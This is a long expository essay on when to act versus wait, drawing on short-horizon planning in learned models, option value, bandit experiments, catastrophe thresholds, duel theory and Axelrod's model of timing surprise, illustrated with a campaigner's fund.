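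*Dual-Frontier* (2026) measures how quickly model errors build up. In one example, the real world gives the same reward at every step after the first, but the agent's model includes a small chance at each step of falling into a dead end with no reward. If that chance is 1%, the agent undervalues a ten-step plan by about 5% and a hundred-step plan by about 37%. For small errors, the absolute shortfall grows with the square of the plan's length.

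*HaM-World* (2026) reports a test on four simulated control tasks with a learned model and a planner that replans at every step. The researchers kept the trained model fixed and varied only the planner's horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, performance on three of the four was between 8.8% and 85.8% worse than at the standard setting of six, and planning took over three times as long. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a planner that instead varies its horizon by state. It estimates how much error its model accumulates around each state and looks further ahead where the model is more reliable.

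The random worlds of 2015 also suited short-sighted planners. Each action led to one of five states out of ten, so after a few steps it made little difference where the agent had started. The worlds contained nothing like a fund that keeps its value until one particular date. A planner who used *g* = 0.65 for the tram campaign would value a win five years away at almost nothing. Jiang, Singh and Tewari later looked for features of a problem that limit the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*. Some of these features concern only the rewards, and others only how actions move the agent between states. Whether short-sightedness is safe therefore depends on the problem as well as on the quality of the forecasts.

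### Short-range forecasts and the cost of adjusting

Millner and Heyen (2021) argue in *Prediction* that an agent with a distant goal does not necessarily need distant forecasts most, because being uncertain about the long run is different from needing to predict it. An agent who can change course will get another forecast of any distant date as that date approaches.

In their model, a decision-maker sets a number in each period, such as the level of a tax, and loses more the further it is from the level that suits current conditions. Changing the number by *d* costs *αd*²/2, where *α* measures how costly adjustment is. A single jump of 10 therefore costs 50*α*, while ten moves of 1 cost 5*α* in total, so early warning reduces the cost by letting her adjust gradually. In every period she receives new forecasts for all future periods, and the economists can vary the forecasts' accuracy separately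 for each number of periods ahead.

If adjustment is free, she needs to know only about current conditions. If it is prohibitively expensive, she never adjusts, so forecasts are useless to her. In between, her best choice is a weighted average of the present setting and the conditions she expects in each coming period. With a discount factor of 0.95 and *α* = 1, Millner and Heyen's formula puts 39% of the weight on the present setting, 39% on conditions this period, 14% on the next and 5% on the one after. At *α* = 3, which they consider fairly large, conditions ten periods away get only about 1/400 as much weight as this period's.

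A small improvement in a long-range forecast loses much of its value once later forecasts can do the same job. Considered alone, it can look very valuable, because the distant future is more uncertain and early warning makes gradual change possible. To account for later forecasts, the economists gave the decision-maker a fixed total amount of forecasting accuracy and asked how she would divide it between near and distant periods. In a 2018 draft of the article, she puts most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead. Higher adjustment costs shift some of it further out, but even when they are very large, she puts very little into forecasts more than ten periods ahead.

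The result depends on her being able to adjust repeatedly. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) gives the contrasting example of a farmer, who cannot change crops two months after planting and so needs a good forecast at the start. The campaigner can revise her slogans, as a government can revise the tax, but spending her fund is more like planting a crop because it is hard to reverse. Millner and Heyen also assume that the decision-maker's actions don't affect the conditions she is adapting to. They think their model suits a town preparing for climate change better than a world trying to prevent it. It may also suit a campaign less well, since a campaign tries to change the outcome.

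In every period, starting with the first, the decision-maker in the model moves part of the way towards the conditions she expects, rather than waiting for the future to become clear.

### What a short-sighted planner does with savings

Suppose an agent has one unit of some resource. The reward for using it is 1 at any of stages 1 to 9, rises to 10 at stage 10, and is 0 afterwards. The discount factor is 0.99 per stage. At stage 1, using the resource immediately is worth 1 and waiting until stage 10 is worth 10 × 0.99⁹, or about 9.14, so an agent who can see all ten stages waits.

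Now suppose the agent looks only three stages ahead. It can spend the unit at stage 1 for 1, at stage 2 for 0.99 or at stage 3 for about 0.98. If it counts anything left over after that as worthless, its best plan is to spend the unit at stage 1. Replanning at stage 2 can't help, because the unit is already gone. An agent that looks nine stages ahead makes the same mistake.

The agent lacks a *terminal value*, the worth that a planner with a limited horizon assigns to its state, including unspent resources, at the end of that horizon. If it values a leftover unit at *W*, keeping the unit for three stages is worth 0.99³ × *W*, or about 0.97*W*. The agent waits if this is more than 1, that is, if *W* is above 1.03. The table shows what happens if it uses the same *W* each time it plans.

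| Terminal value *W* | What the three-stage planner does | Result, valued at stage 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spends at stage 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Spends at stage 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Waits until stage 10, then spends | 9.14 |
| 10 | Waits until stage 10, then spends | 9.14 |
| 11 | Waits, lets stage 10 pass and never spends | 0 |

A leftover unit at stage 4 is actually worth 10 × 0.99⁶, or about 9.4. The planner doesn't need to know this precisely, since any *W* between about 1.03 and 10.3 leads to the best result. But it must choose a *W* in that range at stage 1, and the range depends on a payoff at stage 10, far outside its three-stage window. Justifying waiting therefore requires a long-range forecast, though a rough one may be enough.

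Most premises of the argument for waiting are claims about this terminal value. The saved unit will be worth little if it loses its value, if the agent fails to recognise stage 10, if one unit is too small to matter, or if somebody else settles the matter first. Suppose the agent assigns probability *q* to none of these happening, and the unit is worthless otherwise. Waiting is then worth 9.14*q*, so it is better than spending now only if *q* is above about 11%. If the unit yielded 2 at stage 10 instead of 10, *q* would have to be above 55%.

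A short horizon can also produce endless delay. *LePlanner* (2026) describes a controller that looked five blocks of movement ahead and scored plans only by how close to the goal they ended. When the goal was one block away, a plan that arrived at once got the same score as one that arrived only in the fifth block. The controller kept choosing to arrive at the end of its window, but the window moved forward each time it replanned. It settled at a fixed distance outside the target area, even when given four times as many steps. Changing the scoring to favour prompt arrival reduced that distance from about 0.10 to about 0.04 on the paper's scale. Someone who always plans to spend in the last month of a plan, and extends the plan every month, could delay in the same way.

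Other experiments with learned models suggest that how a planner scores the end of its plan can matter more than how far ahead it looks. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a model and found that the two with the most accurate one-step predictions planned worse than random actions when the goal was far away. They tended to overshoot, and the scoring didn't penalise this until the end of the plan. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a planner succeeded 94% of the time when the goal was 25 steps away but only 26% of the time at 100 steps. After the researchers replaced its score with a learned estimate of how reachable the goal was, it succeeded 98% of the time at both distances.

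That learned estimate served as a terminal value, and its usefulness depended on the quality of the model that supplied its inputs. With another version of the model, whose predictions drifted into states unlike any real ones, using the estimate succeeded only 34% of the time, compared with 70% for a simpler score based on position.

The campaigner's terminal value is her belief that £1,000 in the last month will close the gap by 200 votes. She can consistently hold this belief five years in advance while insisting that she can't tell what a slogan would do this year. Records of earlier campaigns might show that late advertising works reliably once the campaign has tested its messages, without showing which message will win this time. But she can't defend waiting by claiming that nobody can foresee anything five years ahead, because then she would have no idea what her savings will be worth.

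## What is gained and lost by waiting for information

A campaigner who saves her money hopes to know more when she spends it. Economists have worked out the value of waiting for information in decisions about whether to develop wild land or build new factories. Waiting can be valuable enough to justify turning down a profitable investment, but only if the agent learns something in the meantime and can still act afterwards.

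### Option value

*Option value* is the extra value of keeping a choice open until the agent knows more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in 1974, as did Claude Henry. They considered whether to build on a piece of wild land. Building would destroy the wilderness permanently, but people who wait can still build after they learn what it is worth.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a built-up valley will be worth 60 to the next generation, while a wild one will be worth either 100 or 0 with equal chance. If the next generation had to choose without knowing which, it would build, because 60 is more than the average of 50. If it will know, it can keep the valley wild when that is worth 100 and build when it isn't, which gives an average of 80. The option value is the difference between 80 and 60, or 20. Building now is therefore right only if it brings the present generation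 at least 20 more than leaving the valley alone. A planner who forgot that people would learn more would build for any gain to the present generation.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If *B* and *W* are the later values of built and wild land, and E stands for an average over everything that may happen, the option value is

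E[max(*B*, *W*)] − max(E[*B*], E[*W*]).

The value of information is never negative, because someone who chooses after seeing the facts can do at least as well as someone who chooses before. It is zero if no possible news would change the choice.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, says this kind of value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. It adds that both the costs and the benefits of a policy can be irreversible, so it isn't always obvious which choice keeps options open. For example, a government can't recover the money it spends on flood defences, but going without them risks flood losses that are also permanent.

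### A plant to build now or next year

In the standard example, a firm can build a plant now or wait a year. In *TIØ 1*, Siddiqui's lecture notes on energy investment, the plant costs 1,600 and produces one unit a year forever, with no running costs. A unit sells for 200 today. From next year the price will be permanently either 300 or 100, with equal chance. Interest is 10%, so 110 next year is worth 100 today, and an income of 100 a year forever, starting next year, is worth 1,000 today.

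If the firm builds now, it sells one unit for 200 immediately and expects an average of 200 a year after that:

−1,600 + 200 + 2,000 = 600.

If it waits and builds only when the price rises, then half the time it pays 1,600 next year, which is 1,455 in today's money, for an income worth 3,000. Otherwise it does nothing. Waiting is therefore worth

½ × (3,000 − 1,455) = 773.

So the firm should wait, although building now would make a profit. If it waited a year, learned nothing and built anyway, its profit of 600 would be worth 545 today, so the delay costs about 55. Knowing the price adds about 227, which leaves the advantage of 173.

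Fisher argued that the 1974 concept of option value and the investor's option to postpone are equivalent. Postponing has value only because the firm will learn something, and that information has value only because the firm can still act on it. The two can still differ numerically. In the plant example, Fisher's formula gives 227, while the option to postpone is worth 173 after subtracting the cost of the delay.

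How high the price might go does not affect the decision to wait. If the price rises, a firm that built early has gained 200 from the first year's sale and lost 145 by paying for the plant a year sooner, so it is 55 ahead whether the new price is 300 or 3,000. If the price falls to 100, the firm has lost 400 that it could have avoided losing by waiting. Siddiqui calls this the bad news principle and credits it to Ben Bernanke. If the price could fall only to 140, building now would be better. The chance to avoid an expensive mistake justifies waiting, since someone who waits can still take advantage of good news.

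### How good an opportunity has to be

Most investors can wait longer than a year, and news keeps arriving. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, studied a project that a firm can start at any time and whose value changes randomly. They found that, under reasonable assumptions, the firm should wait until the project's benefits are twice its cost.

The earlier working paper, McDonald and Siegel (1982), shows how to calculate this multiple when the cost is fixed. Let *r* be the interest rate, *a* the average yearly growth in the project's value and *s*² the variance of its yearly percentage changes. Find the number *b*, greater than 1, for which

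*r* = *ab* + ½*s*²*b*(*b* − 1).

The firm should invest when the value reaches *b*/(*b* − 1) times the cost. If *r* is 0.02, *a* is zero and *s*² is 0.02 (so the value typically moves by about 14% a year), then *b* is 2 and the firm should invest when the value reaches twice the cost. In that case, a project that would only break even today is worth a quarter of its cost to a firm that can wait.

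The same paper shows that a chance that the project will suddenly become worthless has the same effect as a higher interest rate. The table applies the formula to some cases with higher rates.

| Situation | Benefits needed before investing |
|---|---|
| The project keeps its value on average | 2.00 times the cost |
| It also has a 4% yearly risk of becoming worthless | 1.50 times the cost |
| That risk is 10% a year | 1.33 times the cost |
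| No such risk, but benefits shrink by 5% a year on average | 1.19 times the cost |

Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), built a general theory of investment on the same two features, irreversibility and continuing uncertainty. The theory supports turning down mediocre opportunities but acting on the first one that is good enough, which might come tomorrow. This policy is more flexible than spending nothing before the decisive moment.

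### Undoing mistakes and missing the chance

The case for delaying the plant rests on three assumptions: the firm can't undo the investment, the news arrives whether or not the firm builds, and the opportunity will still be there next year.

If the firm could sell the plant back for the full 1,600 if the price fell, it should build now. Building now would be worth 827, compared with 773 for waiting, because the firm would get the first year's income and still avoid the bad outcome. A partial refund would make building now the better choice only if it exceeded 1,480, or 92.5% of the cost.

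Few investors can recover that much. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, points out that a steel plant is useful only for making steel, so it loses its resale value just when its owner wants to sell. He also counts most spending on marketing and advertising as unrecoverable. The tram campaigner, for example, cannot get a refund for a newspaper advertisement that put voters off.

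If there is a chance *q* that the opportunity vanishes during the year, waiting is worth 773 × (1 − *q*), while building now is still worth 600. Waiting is worth 695 when *q* is 10% but only 541 when it is 30%, and building now is the better choice once *q* is above about 22%. Pindyck's examples of firms that can't wait long include one whose patent or mineral lease is about to expire and one that expects a competitor to enter a market with room for only one firm.

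The value of waiting also depends on how accurate the news is. Suppose that next year the firm gets only a market report on whether the price will be 300 or 100, and learns the actual price after building. If the report is right a fraction *p* of the time, waiting and following it is worth 1,000*p* − 227. That is more than 600 only if the report is right at least 83% of the time.

An agent may also not know how likely the opportunity is to vanish. Auster and Kellner (2023), in *Timing Decisions under Model Uncertainty*, consider a planner who has several plausible estimates of this risk and judges each plan by its worst case. Suppose a product's value grows in proportion to the months spent on it, but a rival may launch first. The best time to launch is month five if the risk of that is 20% a month, and month ten if it is 10%. A cautious planner who can't decide between these two estimates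 launches in month five. In general, when only the deadline is in doubt, such a planner acts as soon as acting is best under any one of the estimates.

Doubt about the payoff can have the opposite effect. If the 10% estimate comes with a payoff that is even 1% lower, it becomes the worst case for anyone thinking of launching today. A short-sighted planner then keeps postponing the launch until month ten, despite the risk of missing the chance under the other estimate. A planner who foresees this procrastination launches at about month five to avoid it.

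### Why more learning ahead does not always favour caution

The *irreversibility effect* is the tendency to hold back from irreversible actions when more information is coming. Arrow, Fisher and Henry found it in all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build on a valley. Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that some conclusions about option value need changing when people can choose how much to develop.

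Expecting information can even make it sensible to commit more resources now. Imagine a town with a budget of 100. Next year it will face either a flood or a drought, protection against each costs 20, and the townspeople will not accept any risk of being unprotected. If they won't find out which is coming until it arrives, they have to save 40 to protect against both. If they expect a reliable warning, they need to save only 20, so they can spend 80 this year instead of 60, even though they can't get that money back.

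Larry Epstein gave a general test in 1980 for whether the effect holds. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, passing the test is sufficient for the effect to hold, and both the test and the effect apply more widely than economists had thought. The effect also holds if information is worth more to a more flexible agent. The plant example meets this condition, because knowing the price is worth 227 to a firm that has kept its money and nothing to a firm that has already built. The town example does not, because a warning is worth less to a town with a larger reserve. It saves a town with a reserve of 20 from an even chance of disaster, but it saves a town with a reserve of 40 only the cost of one set of defences.

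*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also reports that the effect fails when people have a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning they are very unwilling to accept a worse year in exchange for a better one. The townspeople are an extreme case, since they will give up almost anything this year to avoid a disaster next year.

Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, attribute to Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) the view that people should avoid irreversible actions more when their information is worse. On that view, expecting better information can be a reason for less caution. Guillouet and Martimort add that in some settings this expectation can raise present greenhouse gas emissions. The campaigner therefore can't justify holding back only on the grounds that she'll know more later. She also has to expect, as the plant's owner can, that the knowledge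 will make each saved pound more useful rather than let her manage with fewer pounds.

### When only acting brings information

The firm can learn about the price of the plant's product by waiting, because the price changes whether or not the firm builds, but it can't learn about many other unknowns this way. Economists and statisticians study such unknowns with the *two-armed bandit*, a problem named after slot machines in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options and can learn their payoffs only by trying them.

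In an invented example, a campaigner can send out leaflet A, leaflet B or neither each month. Each leaflet either gains 100 votes every month she uses it or loses 120, with equal chance, and one month's use reveals which. On average, the first try loses 10 votes. If she refuses to act until she expects to gain votes, she never sends a leaflet, so after twelve months she has gained no votes and still doesn't know whether either leaflet works.

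She does much better with this policy: try A, keep it if it works, otherwise try B, and stop if both fail.

| What she finds | Chance | Votes after twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| A works | 50% | +1,200 |
| A fails, B works | 25% | +980 |
| Both fail | 25% | −240 |

The average is a gain of 785 votes, so sending one of the leaflets is the right first step, even though she can't tell which is better and each looks slightly worse than sending nothing. She does have to forecast the value of a trial, as a defender of waiting could object, but that forecast is easy because she only has to expect that what works this month will work next month.

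Waiting also leaves her less time to use what she learns. If she starts a month late, the average gain falls from 785 to 710. If she has only one month left, she shouldn't try either leaflet, because there would be no time to benefit from the result.

An agent can also learn too little while acting all the time. Suppose she has a leaflet that reliably gains 20 votes a month and an untested alternative with the same odds as before. If she always uses whichever looks better, she sticks with the reliable leaflet and gains 240 votes in a year. If she tests the alternative first, she gains an average of 650.

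The plant illustrates both kinds of uncertainty. In another of Siddiqui's examples, the price stays at 200, but the cost of building, 1,600 today, will be either 2,400 or 800 next year. Waiting is then worth 636, compared with 600 for building now. If the uncertainty is instead technical, about how difficult the plant is to build, Siddiqui notes that it can be better to begin the first phase to find out. Suppose that a pilot costing 50 would immediately reveal whether the full cost is 2,400 or 800. Since the plant's income is worth 2,200, the firm would go ahead only at the lower cost, so the pilot is worth ½ × 1,400 − 50 = 650. If the firm waited a year without a pilot, it would learn nothing, and the project would be worth only 545.

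When several agents can learn from one another's trials, each has a reason to let someone else go first. Guillouet and Martimort describe a 2025 model by Laiho, Murto and Salmi in which agents act too late because they don't count the value of what others would learn from their actions. Two campaigns for trams in neighbouring cities could each save money by waiting for the other's results, but if both waited, there would be no results to learn from.

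Planners who place nearly all value in the distant future still need to experiment. Khan and Stinchcombe (2014) model such planners in *Patient Preferences, Intergenerational Equity and the Precautionary Principle*. These planners value being able to reverse a decision, but they also value research into its possible harms and benefits, which someone has to carry out.

The leaflet trials work because a bad leaflet does limited damage and its effect is visible within a month. If the effect appeared only on polling day, she could test a leaflet in the first year but would learn the result too late to use it. The tram campaigner has this problem with her early advertisements.

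### When harm may already be under way

A firm that delays building a plant is safe while it waits, but other decision makers may already have set off harm that hasn't appeared yet. The Greenland ice sheet, for example, may have passed the temperature at which rapid melting becomes unavoidable, and nobody would know for a long time. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2026), Liski and Salanié work out what a planner should do in such a case.

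Liski and Salanié's planner controls a quantity such as the number of people infected in an epidemic or the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. If it rises above an unknown threshold, a catastrophe will follow after an unknown delay. The planner can't see whether the quantity has crossed the threshold, only whether the catastrophe has happened. Earlier economists had mostly assumed either that the catastrophe was certain to come eventually or that, if it hadn't happened yet, nobody had triggered it. Liski and Salanié allow for any probability in between, which they call the *legacy of the past*.

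Suppose that past emissions rose in a single surge which had a probability *F* of crossing the threshold, and that a catastrophe, once triggered, arrives at a rate of *k* per year. After *t* years in which nothing has happened, the legacy is

*F* exp(−*kt*) / (1 − *F* + *F* exp(−*kt*)).

If *F* is 50% and the average delay is five years, the legacy falls to 27% after five quiet years and 12% after ten. If the average delay is fifty years, it is still 45% after ten years. So when catastrophes are slow to arrive, a long quiet period is weak evidence of safety.

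The planner now has two reasons not to add another unit to the total. If nobody has triggered the catastrophe yet, the extra unit might do so. If it is already on the way, the extra unit might make it worse. Let *P* be the legacy, *h* the chance that one more unit crosses the threshold if nothing has crossed it so far, *D* the damage from a catastrophe and *m* the extra damage that one more unit adds to a catastrophe already under way. Before discounting for the delay, the expected cost of one more unit is

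(1 − *P*) × *hD* + *Pm*.

Suppose *h* is 2% and *D* is 100, so *hD* is 2. As the legacy rises from zero to 50%, the cost of another unit falls from 2 to 1.5 if *m* is 1, but rises from 2 to 3.5 if *m* is 5. A planner who thinks the catastrophe is probably coming should therefore hold back less, and enjoy the benefits while they last, if holding back would do little to soften it. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. If holding back would soften the catastrophe a great deal, the same belief is a reason for more caution.

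They simulate both cases for an epidemic that could overwhelm the health system. In one simulation, the planner cares more about the economy, and infections start at 32 on the model's scale. The planner lets infections rise until they settle between 50 and 110. They settle at a higher level when the catastrophe seemed more likely at the start. In the other simulation, the planner cares more about preventing deaths, and infections start at 230. The planner begins with a complete lockdown, which lasts longer if the initial legacy is higher. As time passes without a catastrophe, the planner relaxes the lockdown, and infections eventually return to 230.

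In the second simulation, the planner learns by waiting, but only after cutting infections sharply. Carrying on as before while hoping for clearer evidence would make any catastrophe worse, and letting infections reach new highs would also keep adding to the risk. Liski and Salanié find a similar pattern for carbon emissions. If reducing the total would greatly lessen the damage, and the legacy is high enough, the best plan is to cut deeply first and use the remaining allowance later.

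The planner in the model gets no warning between crossing the threshold and the catastrophe. Better monitoring could give a planner earlier warning, so the model probably underestimates how much people can learn by waiting when they can watch a hazard closely.

Guillouet and Martimort study a similar problem in which crossing an unseen tipping point raises the yearly risk of catastrophe, and nothing the planner does afterwards can reduce that risk or the damage. In their model, each year without a catastrophe is a reason for more caution, because it suggests that the tipping point still lies ahead and can be avoided. Liski and Salanié's planner eases the lockdown on the same evidence, because the lockdown was meant to limit the damage from a catastrophe that now seems less likely to be coming.

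The timing of past actions matters too. Guillouet and Martimort compare two histories with the same total pollution, one with most of the emissions long ago and one with a recent surge. Surviving until today is good evidence that the early emissions didn't cross the tipping point, but it is almost no evidence of whether the recent surge did. Two planners who face the same total today should therefore act differently if their histories differ in this way.

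## When to act against an opponent who may act first

A rival is a greater threat to an opportunity than chance is, because a rival can work out when the agent plans to act and move just before. *Pre-emption* means that another party settles the outcome before the waiting agent acts. Under premise 5 of the waiting argument, this cannot happen. Game theorists have studied this danger since the 1940s by working out when two duellists should fire. The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied the related problem of how long to keep a spy or a secret weapon in reserve.

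### The noisy duel

Alice and Bob walk towards each other, each carrying a pistol with one bullet. They start at time 0, when neither can hit anything, and meet at time 1, when neither can miss. Whoever hits the other first wins. In a *noisy* duel each hears the other's shot, so if Alice fires and misses, Bob can win for certain by waiting until time 1 to fire.

The model has uses beyond shooting. O'Reilly's textbook section *5.3 Duels (Optional)* applies it to two companies fighting for control of a third and to bidders in an auction. In *Three Way Duels*, Ha (2019) had in mind businesses choosing when to advertise.

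Let *p* be Alice's chance of hitting if she fires now, and *q* be Bob's. If Alice fires first, she wins with probability *p*. If Bob fires first, she wins whenever he misses, which has probability 1 − *q*. Early on, *p* is less than 1 − *q*, so she would rather let him shoot. Later it is greater, and she would rather shoot first. The change comes when

*p* + *q* = 1,

and it comes at the same moment for Bob. If each player's accuracy equals the time, both should fire at ½.

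Suppose that Alice instead waits until time 1, when she is certain to hit. If Bob knows this, he can fire at time 0.99 and almost always win. Alice is right to hold fire at the start, but waiting until she is certain to hit is the worst thing she can do against an opponent who understands her plan.

Ha also considers a short-sighted Bob whose accuracy is *t*² at time *t*, while Alice's is still *t*. Both should now fire later, at about *t* = 0.62, where *t* + *t*² = 1, because waiting is safer for Alice when Bob is less accurate. Alice then wins 62% of the time.

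The tram campaigner can use the same rule if a rival group may get the question settled by law in year three. Her forecast is right with probability *p*, and the rivals will succeed with probability *q*. If the right message in the first year would win the vote for good, she should spend early when *p* + *q* exceeds 1. If her forecast is right 80% of the time, she should spend early when the rivals' chance of success exceeds 20%.

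Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether two rational opponents could drive each other to attack because each fears the other will attack out of fear. A similar process occurs in the duel. If Alice expects Bob to fire at 0.8, she should fire at 0.79, and if he expects that, he should fire at 0.78. With equal accuracies, the process stops at ½, because an earlier shot misses so often that each would rather let the other take it. If both could hit 90% of the time from the start, nothing would stop the process, and both should fire immediately.

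### The silent duel

If the pistols are silent, Alice can't tell whether Bob has already fired, so firing at exactly ½ is no longer safe. If Bob fires just before then, he hits half the time, and when he misses, she hits half the time, so she loses twice as often as she wins. He can exploit any other fixed time in the same way, so she has to choose her moment at random.

Suppose that accuracy equals time and that Alice fires at a random time *x*, never before *a*, with density *f*(*x*). Her average chance of hitting is then the average value of *x*, which we call *M*. Let *h*(*y*) be the part of *M* that comes from shots before time *y*, that is, the integral of *x f*(*x*) from *a* to *y*.

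If Bob fires at time *y*, Alice's chance of winning minus her chance of losing is *x* − (1 − *x*)*y* when she fires before him and (1 − *y*)*x* − *y* when she fires after him. Averaged over her possible firing times, this is

*M* − *y* + *y*(2*h*(*y*) − *M*).

The two are equally matched, so she looks for a density that makes this zero whenever Bob fires between *a* and 1.

- At *y* = 1, *h* equals *M*, so 2*M* − 1 = 0 and *M* is ½.
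- At *y* = *a*, *h* is zero, so ½ − *a* − *a*/2 = 0 and *a* is ⅓.
- In between, *h*(*y*) = ¾ − 1/(4*y*). Its slope, 1/(4*y*²), must equal *y f*(*y*), so *f*(*y*) = 1/(4*y*³).

Alice should therefore never fire before ⅓, and should then fire at a random time with density 1/(4*t*³). Ha reaches the same answer by a longer route, using Samuel Karlin's 1959 textbook. Bob can't gain by firing before ⅓ either. If he fires at 0.2, he wins 20% of the time. Alice hits in half of the remaining 80%, so she wins 40% of the time, twice as often as he does.

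Under this policy, Alice has fired by time *t* with probability (9 − 1/*t*²)/8, if Bob has not hit her first. That is 62.5% at time ½, when the shooting in a noisy duel would only be starting, and 84% at time ⅔. In a noisy duel she can wait because she will hear Bob fire his only shot. In a silent duel she can't hear it, so she has to fire sooner, when her aim is worse, and both players miss in a quarter of these duels.

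Ha also considers a duel that begins when both players can already shoot fairly well. If their starting accuracy is ⅓ or less, nothing changes. If it is above ½, both should fire immediately. In between, they should sometimes fire immediately and sometimes wait. With a starting accuracy of 0.4, for example, Alice should fire immediately 62.5% of the time and otherwise wait until her accuracy is at least ½. So in this model, an agent who enters a contest late, when forecasts are already more likely to be right than wrong, has no reason to wait.

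### More bullets, earlier shots

Most agents can act more than once. Suppose the duel is noisy again, accuracy equals time, and Alice has *m* bullets and Bob has *n*. Suppose also that each player's chance of winning equals their share of the remaining bullets, which is true once one side has run out.

If Alice fires first at time *t*, she wins at once with probability *t*. Otherwise she has *m* − 1 of the remaining *m* + *n* − 1 bullets. If Bob fires first and misses, she has *m* of the remaining *m* + *n* − 1. She is indifferent when

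*t* + (1 − *t*)(*m* − 1)/(*m* + *n* − 1) = (1 − *t*)*m*/(*m* + *n* − 1),

which gives

*t* = 1/(*m* + *n*).

Substituting this time into either side of the equation gives her a winning chance of *m*/(*m* + *n*), so the assumption about shares holds for every number of bullets.

Positselskaya (2007) gives a general condition for these times in *Nonantagonistic noisy duels of discrete type with an arbitrary number of actions*, and credits it to Fox and Kimeldorf. When the two accuracies are equal, 1/(*m* + *n*) satisfies this condition, so the first shot comes at ½ with one bullet each, at ⅓ with two against one, and at 1/20 with ten each.

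The critical moment to fire depends on the total number of bullets, not on who has more of them, so it is the same for both players. If Alice has one bullet and Bob has five, that moment is ⅙. Her single bullet gives her a one-in-six chance of winning, and saving it for a better shot would only let Bob use his extra bullets while she waited. A poorly supplied agent therefore has to be ready to act early against a well-supplied rival, even though it may be reluctant to risk what little it has on an early attempt.

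Positselskaya also drops the assumption that one player's gain is the other's loss. The firing times stay the same however much each player values winning or fears losing, because the last player with a bullet can always wait until time 1. Somebody therefore wins, and each player wants the best chance of being that person. Alice shouldn't wait longer just because defeat would be a disaster for her.

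Silent duels with several bullets are harder. Restrepo studied the case where the players have different numbers of bullets, according to *Stochastic Marksmanship Contest Games with Random Termination* (Saito and Dohi, 2015). Kun looked for Restrepo's solution after a colleague brought him a problem of the same form, and he remembered the solution as involving integrals and "curious discontinuities" (*Silent Duels and an Old Paper of Restrepo*, 2018).

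### Resources that can be divided

Unlike a bullet, a campaign fund can be spent in very small amounts. Shapley (1949), in *Note on Duels with Continuous Firing*, proved that players in certain duels do not need to randomise if they can vary their rate of fire continuously. *Duels with Continuous Firing* solves the silent version for evenly matched players, and the same plan works if the duel is noisy. Kimeldorf and Lang (1977) describe optimal plans in which a player starts firing partway through the duel and spreads the fire over the time that remains.

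The formula for several bullets shows roughly how this works. Suppose Alice and Bob each divide their one bullet into ten parts, which hit as often as the whole bullet when fired together. Each part then hits with probability 1 − (1 − *t*)^(1/10). With twenty parts between them, the first shot comes when this probability reaches 1/20, at time 0.40. If both fire at a similar rate and keep missing, they have used half their ammunition by time 0.65 and save a little until just before time 1. As the parts get smaller, the time of the first shot falls toward about 0.39.

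A rival therefore gives the owner of a divisible fund a reason to spend nothing for a while, then to spend steadily and keep some back to the end. The argument for waiting holds only for that first period. A campaigner also has a reason to start later than a duellist would, because a bad slogan loses votes as well as money, whereas a missed shot uses up one of Alice's bullets but doesn't help Bob.

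A contest may also end before anyone has succeeded. Saito and Dohi analyse one in which two players shoot at separate targets, the first to hit wins, and an umpire may stop play at a random moment. Suppose a shot at time *t* hits with probability *t*, and the umpire is equally likely to stop play at any moment between 0 and 1. A shot planned for time *t* then succeeds with probability *t*(1 − *t*), so a player with no rival should fire at ½ and will succeed a quarter of the time. A player who can hear her rival's shots can let him fire first at *t* and, if he misses, fire at ½ herself, which succeeds with probability (1 − *t*)/4. Firing first is better once *t* passes ¼. Without the umpire, that threshold would be ½, so the risk of an early end means she should be ready to fire first sooner.

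### Resources that use reveals

In a duel the prize stays the same, and only the chance of winning it changes. In *The rational timing of surprise*, Axelrod (1979) considered the opposite case, where an action will work today but the agent doesn't know whether something more important will come along later. His examples are double agents, broken codes, spies and new weapons, each of which may be revealed when it is used. A government that has broken an enemy's code can act on what it reads this week, but the enemy may then change the code before a bigger battle.

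In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) adapted the model to methods of breaking into computer systems. Each year the agent sees how much is at stake and decides whether to use its method. It knows how often each level of stakes occurs, but not what future stakes will be. An unused method still works the next year with probability *P*, which they call its *persistence*, since the target may find and repair the weakness anyway. A used method still works the next year with the lower probability *S*, its *stealth*. The discount factor is *w*.

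The agent sets a threshold *T* and uses the method whenever the stakes reach it. Let *u* be the probability of that in any year and *G* the average stakes when it happens. The value *V* of owning the method is then

*V* = *u*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *u*)*wPV*,

and solving for *V* gives

*V* = *uG* / (1 − *wP* + *uw*(*P* − *S*)).

A low threshold makes *u* large and *G* small, and a high one does the reverse.

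Suppose a die roll sets the stakes each year, *w* is 0.9, and the method has only a 10% chance of surviving use. The table shows the method's value for each threshold.

| Lowest roll on which the agent acts | Value if the unused method survives a year 90% of the time | Value if it survives 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.85 | 3.85 |
| 2 | 4.22 | **3.92** |
| 3 | 4.48 | 3.80 |
| 4 | **4.55** | 3.42 |
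| 5 | 4.26 | 2.74 |
| 6 | 3.23 | 1.64 |

The agent should act when today's stakes exceed what it would lose in the future by acting, which is *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*. This loss is 3.3 if the method keeps well and 1.4 if it doesn't, so the best thresholds are 4 and 2, respectively.

An agent that waited for a six would lose 29% of the method's best value in the first case and 58% in the second. The chance that the method would stop working before a six came up is a third in the first case and 71% in the second.

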